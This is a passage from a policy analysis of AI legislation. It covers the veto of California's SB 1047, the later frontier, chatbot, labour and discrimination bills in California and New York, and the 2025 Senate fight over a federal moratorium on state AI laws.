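Organisations that specialise in the social effects of AI played a smaller part in the campaign than actors did. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, told the Assembly committee in June that they would support the bill if the legislature amended it. The committee's list doesn't include the changes they wanted. The registered opponents were almost all business groups, including insurers, fuel retailers and an association of road barricade suppliers, and none was a civil rights or AI ethics organisation.

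The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, the ACLU and EPIC are not on those June lists or among the allies the sponsors named after the veto. The lists don't show whether these organisations disliked the bill or had other work. They may have stayed out because the bill would have done nothing about discrimination or surveillance, or because the sponsors argued for it with warnings that some ethics researchers considered advertising. A separate bill against algorithmic discrimination was before the legislature in the same session, and an organisation with limited staff could reasonably have put its effort there without opposing SB 1047.

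Other groups concerned with corporate power were friendlier to SB 1047. Consumer Watchdog presented the bill as a chance to avoid repeating the failure to regulate social media. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, best known for his work on copyright and the internet, was among the experts the bill's sponsors offered to journalists.

The clearest cooperation between the two agendas took place inside the legislature. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 1047 in June, had written the session's main bill on algorithmic discrimination. Her committee's staff called basic risk assessments and a ban on releasing the most dangerous models "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. They quoted both the extinction statement and the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, whose principles include protection from discrimination. The committee also strengthened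 the bill by making independent audits compulsory, which suggests that Bauer-Kahan did not see catastrophic risk as a distraction from bias.

### Present harms as an argument against the bill

Opponents nevertheless used present harms to argue against SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House Science Committee, did so most directly. In an August letter to Wiener, she argued that he had concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable problems such as misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs. The bill did leave those problems out, but that is a good reason to reject it only if it prevents the legislature from addressing them, and legislators sent Newsom 38 AI bills that session, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024).

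Business groups made a related argument. The California Chamber of Commerce complained to the Assembly committee that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". On this view, the state should regulate a program that screens job applicants or patients, but not the general model underneath. Many people in the ethics camp also want rules for such applications, but a company can use the argument to oppose a bill on models without having to accept a bill on hiring.

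The libertarian-leaning R Street Institute, the Chamber of Progress and six other organisations called the harms theoretical and wanted the state to punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating developers in advance (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). Punishment after the event can deter a fraudster who fears prison, but it is less likely to deter someone who is prepared to kill thousands of people, and it happens only after the victims have died.

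Most of the opposition's other arguments were about cost and innovation. LAist reports that the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against it, and the Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto. In a September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) added that developers would face liability "regardless of culpability". This claim is hard to reconcile with the final text, which required developers to take reasonable care.

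By then Wiener had made several concessions. In August the Assembly removed a planned Frontier Model Division that would have supervised developers, along with perjury charges for making false statements to it. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The amendments reduced the burden on developers but didn't add the protections against bias or deepfakes that some people wanted.

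### The bills that Newsom signed

On 17 September, with SB 1047 still on his desk, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas (computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance) at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a replica, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. Newsom also signed bills against election deepfakes that day, during a conference held by the software company Salesforce. NOW's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation* reports that Wiener held an online press conference the same day, where NOW, youth groups and doctors backed SB 1047.

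When Pillsbury counted, Newsom had signed eight AI bills, including measures on sexual deepfakes. Laws against present harms could still be blocked in court after he signed them. On 2 October, a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, one of the election deepfake laws, on free-speech grounds.

The signings resemble the carve-out in the model of a package vote, because they gave the actors what they wanted in separate laws. A person in touch with the artists told The Verge that some thought Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great publicity so that people would believe he had dealt with AI. Others still trusted him. If he hoped to separate the actors from the safety groups, he failed, because the artists published their letter a week later. But unlike the 15 legislators in the model, the actors had no vote on SB 1047, so Newsom could keep their goodwill on replicas and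 still veto it. The signings also gave him a record of action on AI to show everyone else.

Bauer-Kahan's bill on algorithmic discrimination, AB 2930, did not get as far as the replica bills. It covered automated tools that help make consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), developers and users of these tools would have had to assess the tools' impact. People would have had the right to know that someone was using such a tool, to opt out, and to receive an explanation of how it worked. The session ended on 31 August without a final Senate vote, so the bill did not reach Newsom.

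AB 2930, the ethics camp's most important bill, died in the same week that the safety camp's, SB 1047, passed. This would support the distraction argument only if there were some sign that legislators dropped AB 2930 to make time for SB 1047. The number of AI bills they passed suggests that time was not the main constraint, and Bauer-Kahan's committee had supported both bills.

### The veto message

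In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so the law could give people a false sense of security. This is a reasonable criticism of the bill's $100 million minimum training cost. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold as developers learned to train capable models with less computing power, but a model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt, even if it could help someone build a weapon. The Assembly committee's staff noticed this problem in June and thought the legislature might have to lower the figure later. But the criticism supports a wider bill, and Newsom also worried that this one would restrict innovation too much.

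His other main objection was that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether people used it in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The Chamber of Commerce had made nearly the same distinction in June. Regulating by use works well for discrimination, since a biased model does its damage when an employer or a bank relies on it for a decision, but it works badly for the harms in SB 1047. Someone at home can ask a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and that use involves no high-risk environment or critical decision.

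Newsom's phrase about basic functions is also misleading about the burden. The bill's duties fell on the company that trained the model, not on a shop that used it to answer customers' questions. He was right that the developer would have had to meet the same standard even if most customers used its model for harmless tasks, but the developer cannot know in advance which customer will be dangerous.

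Newsom accepted only part of the distraction argument. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that California should leave the subject to Washington. But he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". Evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened has to come from tests of what models can do, and SB 1047 would have required developers to run and record such tests.

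In the sponsors' release, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The veto message gives the governor's stated reasons, but people involved in the campaign offered others. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" in the sponsors' release. There is good circumstantial evidence for this. Newsom said at the Salesforce conference that AI "is a space where we dominate and I want to maintain our dominance", and The Verge reports that no other AI bill on his desk had provoked as much resistance from the industry. In August he had arranged a deal with Google that ended proposals to tax technology platforms in support of local journalism. But the industry was divided, with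 Elon Musk in favour of the bill and Anthropic cautiously positive. The evidence also doesn't show whether Newsom was pressured or persuaded, and he may already have agreed with AI companies because he considered them vital to his state.

With support from senior Democrats, Newsom could veto a popular bill without looking like a servant of the technology companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Lofgren and Ro Khanna were among eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation who opposed it. After Wiener amended the bill in August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes in a letter to the Speaker of the state Assembly but still saw "substantial problems". The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) cites Pelosi and other members of Congress, and the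 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) cites Lofgren and Khanna. Because industry groups relied on these Democrats, it is difficult to separate their influence from the industry's. Opposing the bill also wasn't the party's settled position, since Democrats in the legislature had passed it by large majorities.

Newsom may also have meant what he wrote about the bill's design. Before the veto, he had publicly expressed doubts about the bill's effect on open-source developers and about "hypothetical" risks, which were consistent with his veto message. But by Wiener's account, the governor's office had not raised its objections during the legislative process, when they could have changed the text. Newsom then asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University to propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) points out that Li was a vocal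 opponent of SB 1047 and the founder of an AI company that had raised $230 million. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that also singled out the largest models, so that focus can't have been his decisive objection to SB 1047. He is more likely to have objected to the liability and the duty not to release a dangerous model.

A week or two before deciding on the bill, Governor Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this one depended on how persuasive the last person to call him had been. If that was more than a joke, access to him in the final days mattered more than how many supporters each side listed.

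A split between the ethics and safety camps is the weakest explanation for the veto. Newsom did contrast present dangers with hypothetical ones, and Lofgren's letter shows that Democrats could use that contrast to oppose the bill. But unions, feminists and parents had asked him to sign, and no civil rights group was among the registered opponents. A letter from AI Now or the ACLU probably would not have changed his mind when the state's labour federation had not. The allies who did join also stayed loyal. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, NOW's president, Nunes, blamed the governor and his "false arguments", and repeated her claim that unregulated AI would harm vulnerable groups most.

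AB 2930 also failed, even though it dealt with a present harm and with high-risk decisions, as Newsom and the Chamber of Commerce said AI laws should. The replica laws protect an organised group from a specific practice, whereas AB 2930 and SB 1047 would both have required companies to keep examining their systems for risks. Two bills are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a bill's chances in California that year depended more on what it would demand of companies than on whether the harm had already happened.

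## Separate bills for separate harms: California and New York after SB 1047

California's legislators returned to AI in 2025 with separate bills for different harms. One dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models, two with companion chatbots, one with software used in decisions to fire people, and one with discrimination. New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, the same year. A legislator could vote for any of these bills without supporting the others.

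| Bill | Main duty | Main supporters | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents | Encode and the Secure AI Project (safety); Economic Security California Action (economic policy) | Business and technology associations | Became law, September 2025 |
| SB 243, California | Companion chatbots remind users they are not human and follow a protocol on self-harm | Megan Garcia and other parents | Some children's groups, who thought it too weak | Became law, October 2025 |
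| AB 1064, California | No companion chatbots for children unless they are "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms | Common Sense Media and other children's groups | Technology associations | Veto, October 2025 |
| SB 7, California | No firing or discipline by software alone; advance notice to workers | California Federation of Labor Unions | Business groups | Veto, October 2025; a narrower version became law in 2026 |
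| AB 1018, California | Bias tests, notice and appeals for automated decisions | SEIU California and TechEquity Action | More than 70 groups, with the technology industry prominent | No final vote in 2025 or 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (safety); ParentsTogether Action (children) | Technology associations and investors | Became law in weaker form, December 2025 |

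The bills' supporters overlapped less than the idea of separate bills suggests. Groups outside the safety camp helped both frontier bills, but the sponsors of the labour and discrimination bills all came from the present-harms side.

### Newsom's choices in 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. According to MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025), major AI companies must disclose how they reduce potentially catastrophic risks from advanced models. A release from the Governor of California (2025) also lists whistleblower protections and a civil penalty that the Attorney General can enforce. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

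The two chatbot bills reached Newsom together. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, every three hours if the user is a minor. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer suicidal users to crisis services, as Newsday reports. AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much stricter. It would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* explains. Few developers could promise that about a language model, and Newsom wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) and its allies had asked him to veto it, complaining of vague definitions and "unreasonable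 knowledge standards".

On 13 October, Newsom signed Padilla's bill and vetoed Bauer-Kahan's, which he could do because they were separate bills. A California governor can strike spending items from a bill but must sign or veto the rest as a whole, so a combined chatbot bill would have forced him to accept the near-ban or give up the reminders. Supporters of a strict rule might therefore prefer a combined bill, but only if they think the governor would sign it rather than veto it.

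Newsom also vetoed SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", that day. Its two main protections would have barred employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers, and from using software to punish workers for unionising, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, told legislators and the public that "bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). Newsom said he shared the concern, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to harmless tools too, according to HR Dive, and he thought forthcoming privacy regulations already covered part of the subject.

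The legislature did not send AB 1018 to Newsom that session. The bill was Bauer-Kahan's successor to AB 2930, the discrimination bill that died in 2024. It passed the Assembly 50 to 16, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018*, and then cleared two Senate committees. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for it in committee. LAist reported that Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to the following year in the last hours of the session, to allow more talks with Newsom and the bill's opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the industry's objections.

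### How New York's RAISE Act changed

The main cuts to New York's RAISE Act came after the legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025. The bill, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, applied as passed to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. It required them to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

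Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed replacing most of the bill's text with language from SB 53. She signed the bill in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it the following year. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53. New York kept some stricter rules. Developers there must report an incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

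The bill's supporters were as mixed as SB 1047's. Hinton and Bengio backed it, and The Verge reported that more than 150 parents had signed a letter, organised by ParentsTogether Action and The Tech Oversight Project, asking Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, opposed it, and so did the super PAC Leading the Future, which announced its campaign against Bores while Hochul was still deciding. The bill became law without the provision that most resembled a product safety standard.

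### Did separation get the frontier laws passed?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act appear to be good evidence that frontier rules pass when nobody ties them to other subjects, though SB 53 is weaker evidence than it looks. SB 1047 was also a separate bill, from the same author and before the same governor, so separation can't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law.

SB 53 drops SB 1047's yearly outside audits and its ban on releasing dangerous models. A developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risks and follow it, but the state doesn't set a standard for that approach. Companies that already write safety policies can comply at little cost, which partly explains why the industry fought the bill less hard. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. Business associations still objected, but a governor worried about driving companies away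 had reason to take note of support from one of the largest.

Newsom also had political cover that he had lacked in 2024, because signing SB 53 meant following advice he had asked for. The expert group he appointed after the veto recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in June 2025, and Wiener wrote all three into the bill. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the signing as the end of "a tumultuous year of negotiations", so the text probably reflects bargaining as well as the experts' advice.

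The RAISE Act supports the same explanation. It was a separate bill with strong duties and passed the legislature easily, but Hochul wanted it weakened before she would sign. Four of the five Californian bills also had the votes to pass. In both states the governor was harder to persuade than the legislature, and had reasons to care about companies' objections that most legislators did not share.

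With so few bills, nobody can say how much the weaker duties, the milder opposition and the experts' advice each contributed, because all three arrived together. A fair test of separation would also need a bill that combined frontier rules with labour or discrimination rules and imposed duties about as strict as those in the separate bills, but neither governor received one. At most, the 2025 vetoes suggest that joining SB 53 to SB 7 would have been risky, because Newsom's complaint about notices to workers would then have applied to the whole package, and he might have vetoed the frontier rules too.

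### Additions to the laws in 2026

Passing a weak law first can be a way to get a stronger one later, and California did add to both SB 53 and SB 243 within a year. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two legislators paired their bills on independent assessment of AI. According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a page from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, Bauer-Kahan's bill creates a registry of AI auditors, and McNerney's directs a state agency to approve and regulate independent organisations that assess the risks of large models. Newsom signed both. The review is voluntary, so it falls well short of the compulsory audits in SB 1047, but it gives the state a supply of qualified auditors if a later legislature wants to require audits.

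Bauer-Kahan and McNerney had also written the main discrimination and labour bills of 2025, which is better evidence of an alliance between the two agendas than a shared signature. The legislature also passed AB 1864, which addresses a catastrophic risk outside the AI companies. It requires companies that make genetic material to order to verify their customers' identities and check what they are sending, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

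The addition to SB 243 was larger. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Newsom, in his veto of AB 1064, had promised to develop a children's AI bill for 2026. Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure rather than rely on him, OpenAI proposed a rival one, and the two merged them in January 2026. The combined measure would have required independent safety audits. The legislature instead adopted that idea in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September.

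Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, call SB 1119 the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators to both conduct comprehensive assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. It also requires age verification and a default limit on how long a child can chat. The law lets companies offer these chatbots to children, which AB 1064 would have made very difficult, but a child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Other bills from the session left enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Children's groups thus got weaker limits on which products companies may sell than they had sought in 2025, but stronger rules on what happens when a product hurts someone.

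### Labour recovers

Newsom signed SB 947, McNerney's second attempt at a workplace bill, on 30 September 2026. Forkast (2026) reports that it passed the Senate by 28 to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14. At the end of 2025, the claim that separate bills leave labour without protections had seemed sound, because the frontier bill had become law and the workplace bill had not.

Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, reports that McNerney had made two large concessions. He removed the duty to notify workers in advance, which Newsom had criticised, and dropped protections for gig workers, which Uber and Lyft had fought. From July 2027, Californian employers may not rely solely on software to fire or discipline someone. If they rely primarily on software, they must have a person check the decision against other information, such as a manager's evaluation, and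 must give the worker written notice afterwards. The law also forbids employers to use software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them, so the unions kept some of SB 7's protection for organising.

This looks like the pattern of SB 53, where a narrower bill succeeded after a broader one had failed. But this time business opposition persisted. WilmerHale reports that the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947 and still considered its definitions too broad. The unions, however, could offer Newsom political support. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) writes that labour leaders presented him with nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven. According to the Labor Federation's list, these included limits on workplace surveillance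 and a duty to disclose when technology causes mass layoffs.

Nobody outside the governor's office can tell whether the concessions or the threat mattered more. Few researchers in either camp could make such a threat, and this one worked without a joint platform. Some allies outside the labour movement still welcomed the result. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts SB 947 and a ban on monitoring workers' emotions among the year's wins for the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

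Labour did not win every bill over business objections. AB 1979 prevents health care providers from letting AI replace the judgement of licensed staff, and nurses called its signing historic. But CalChamber (2026) had dropped its opposition by July because amendments had removed the provisions it considered most onerous. Newsom vetoed two other bills that unions wanted for health care workers.

### Discrimination stays behind

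The claim is much stronger for discrimination. AB 1018 came back in August 2026 in a reduced form. A year earlier, Samantha Gordon of TechEquity had described its protections as simple: companies would test their tools for bias and tell people when AI played a role in critical decisions about them. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* reproduces the version of 28 August, whose section on developers requires them to supply instructions and technical information and to keep records, but does not mention tests for bias. People would still have had the right to learn that an organisation had used an AI tool and to appeal against a decision.

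AB 1018 still failed after losing its most important duty. The Senate had the bill ready for a final vote on 30 August, a day before the session ended, but GovBuddy showed no such vote as of 1 September, and Tobey and colleagues do not include the bill in their survey of what the legislature passed. SB 53, SB 947 and the RAISE Act all became law after their authors made concessions, but AB 1018 is the best counterexample to the idea that weakening a bill's duties gets it passed.

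Its breadth may be part of the reason. AB 1018 concerned one kind of harm, but it covered decisions about employment, education, housing, health care, finance, public benefits and insurance. Employers, landlords, hospitals, banks and insurers could each have reason to oppose it, so the bill had some of the disadvantages of bundling even though it came from a single camp. Its labour support was also limited. SEIU California co-sponsored it, but it can't have been one of the nine bills on which the unions made their endorsement depend, because all nine reached Newsom.

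Narrower rules on bias have done better. The governor's release includes a new duty for developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias, in a bill that Tobey and colleagues identify as SB 503. A legislature could continue one sector at a time and face fewer opponents on each bill. But advocates would need a new coalition every time, and for now the law helps a patient whose treatment depends on a biased tool but not a tenant rejected by a similar one.

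## Trading one protection for another: the fight over federal preemption

On 22 May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. This is an example of preemption, in which a federal rule blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress had passed very little AI legislation, so most of what either camp had won, or could soon hope to win, was in the states. Each camp could therefore oppose the provision for its own reasons. The ethics camp stood to lose Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, while the safety camp stood to lose SB 53 and the RAISE Act before a governor could sign either bill.

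### What the House passed

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed by 215 votes to 214, as Sullivan reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025). The approved text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This wording covered the main subjects of both camps. "AI models" included the frontier systems that worry the safety camp, and automated decision systems included any program whose score, classification or recommendation influences or replaces a human decision, such as software that ranks job applicants.

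The bill's exceptions were narrow. States could keep laws that made AI easier to deploy. They could also apply general laws to AI, as long as those laws treated comparable software without AI the same way. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper against the moratorium, points out that AI usually replaces a person, so there may be no comparable software. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought one exception might save state privacy laws, but she told The Markup that nobody could count on courts to agree (*Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*, 2025).

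The House version also exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty, an exception missing from the earlier text quoted in *Ten Years of Total Immunity*. A state could therefore have kept prosecuting people who publish sexual deepfakes. The exception would not have protected Colorado's discrimination law or the two frontier bills, which relied on civil penalties.

### From a ban to a funding condition

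To pass the budget bill with a simple majority, the Senate had to follow the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that are mainly about policy other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he first proposed barring states that regulate AI from BEAD, a $42 billion broadband fund. He then limited the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. On 21 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that the provision could stay, according to CFO Dive.

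This version looked much weaker, because a state could refuse its share of the $500 million and keep its laws. California would have had little reason to give up its AI rules for so little money. But opponents warned that states could lose the larger fund as well. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could deny a state its broadband money unless it also took the new money and its conditions (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). The warning gave rural states a reason to object even if they had no AI laws to protect. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that tying the moratorium to broadband "backfired".

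### Who objected, and in whose words

The opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. One letter from legislators had 260 Republican and 259 Democratic signatures. Many of these officials wanted to protect their own power to make laws, and may have had no firm view on bias or rogue AI.

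Populist conservatives mattered because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that the activist Mike Davis urged viewers on Steve Bannon's show to call their senators about "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Davis said he also texted President Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation opposed the moratorium too. Many of these conservatives distrusted technology companies because they believed social media platforms had suppressed their speech during the pandemic.

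Unions, civil rights organisations, songwriters, children's groups and AI safety organisations joined them, but hardly anyone publicly cited catastrophic risk. Cantwell's long list of threatened laws covers chatbots, discrimination, rent-setting software, election deepfakes and robocalls, but includes no law on frontier models. ARI, which has funding from safety-focused donors, attacked the provision for endangering laws that protect children and musicians. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene came closer to the safety camp's case when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be able to do within a decade.

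The safety groups' choice of arguments made sense, since a senator is more likely to know a worried parent than someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence. But it also carried the risk that opponents who heard only about children and musicians would offer to protect only those groups.

### The offer to Blackburn

Cruz made that offer to Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic. She had long campaigned for children's online safety, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Curi reported on 26 June that Blackburn had privately proposed a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits for injury, and child-safety laws. Her proposal would have affected the two camps differently, because it exempted Colorado's existing law but not the frontier bills in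 California and New York, which were not yet law.

The deal she and Cruz announced on Sunday 29 June gave her less. Its term was five years, and it replaced the general exemption for existing laws with a list of the kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". But those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

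| Group | What the deal offered | What it left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Children's groups | A named exemption, subject to the burden test | Rules aimed at chatbots or recommendation algorithms |
| Performers | A named exemption, subject to the burden test | Probably the ELVIS Act itself |
| Unions and consumer groups | An exemption for general laws, subject to the burden test | Rules on automated management, and lawsuits over harm from AI |
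| Civil rights groups | No exemption for laws against algorithmic discrimination | Colorado's law and similar bills |
| Safety groups | No exemption for frontier rules | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

All of them also gained from the shorter term, though it meant less to people who expect dangerous systems within a few years. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, written from the safety side, welcomed the cut to five years because the moratorium might end "before our fate is sealed". But it complained that the deal still banned anything that would help "where it counts", and that Blackburn was focusing on "the wrong threats", such as child safety. This reverses the ethics camp's distraction argument. If the named exemptions had worked, the safety camp would have had to persuade Blackburn to hold out for laws she had shown little interest in.

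### Why the offer failed

The exemptions probably didn't work. Within hours of the text's release, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that a comma separates the words "undue or disproportionate burden" from the list of protected laws. This suggests that the test applies to every item on the list, not just the last one, judge-made common law. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, because AI makes it easy to copy a voice. A law aimed at a harm specific to AI will nearly always burden AI more than other technologies, so the deal gave the least protection to the laws Blackburn most wanted to save. Arnold and Bullock also expected that companies could sue states over the question, so even a law that survived might have spent years in court.

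The R Street Institute, whose scholar Adam Thierer had first proposed a moratorium, defended the deal. Its paper *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* said the named exemptions only clarified that general laws would survive. The institute thought states were likely to exploit the exemptions by regulating AI under another label. This is a reasonable worry for someone who wants a moratorium, and it explains why Cruz might want a burden test. But it also means that the test was there to limit the exemptions, since Cruz could otherwise have deleted it and kept Blackburn's support.

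The groups the deal was supposed to satisfy rejected it almost immediately. Common Sense Media complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* that the senators had written the new language "without our input". Songwriters of North America said any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. The AFL-CIO called the deal "dangerously worse" than the original in one respect, because the burden test could also block ordinary lawsuits for fraud or negligence. Committee Democrats chose these statements, so they are not a representative sample of opinion, but they come from organisations in every group the carve-outs named.

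More than 130 organisations made the same objection in a joint letter on 30 June. They included the NAACP, the research institute Data & Society and the American Federation of Teachers, along with Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Unlike most of the coalitions described so far, this one had members from both camps and both sides of politics. The signatories asked only for the removal of the moratorium, arguing mainly that the exemptions for children and artists would fail.

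IAPP's *A view from DC*, a privacy association's column, suggests that this letter changed Blackburn's mind and that she broke with Cruz when he refused to remove the burden test. On Monday night she joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. If this account is right, the outcome depended on a drafting dispute. Cruz might have kept her support by exempting protections for children and performers without that test, which would have left laws on discrimination and frontier AI open to preemption.

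### What 99 to 1 means

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists it as record vote 363, on a motion "to strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence".

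The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted for the amendment after withdrawing his compromise, and senators who favoured a moratorium had nothing to gain by defending a lost provision. Republicans held 53 seats, so even with every Democrat and independent against the moratorium, opponents needed four Republicans to remove it. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine were two. Cruz claimed that the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He had reasons to exaggerate, but the vote could have been much closer.

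Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but didn't mention the Republican governors. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the campaign worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine, and that they could have dismissed it more easily if safety donors had organised it. The governors' opposition supports his point, since Cruz could hardly present Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, as part of a campaign by the left or by effective altruists.

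Blackburn's change of mind may also have hurt two of her priorities, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas. IAPP reports that both bills had become much less likely to pass and that leaders of the commerce committees in both chambers were frustrated with her. Children's groups therefore kept their state laws but may have lost some of their chance at a federal one.

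### Who would accept a trade

Most supporters of the trade already wanted preemption. TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised both senators and called the deal a pause on state laws about "AI model development", although the text also covered software that employers and landlords use. Senator Todd Young of Indiana, by contrast, favoured an even shorter moratorium to force Congress to write its own rules, IAPP reports. None of the children's, artists' or labour organisations quoted in these accounts wanted to give up other state laws in return for its own exemption.

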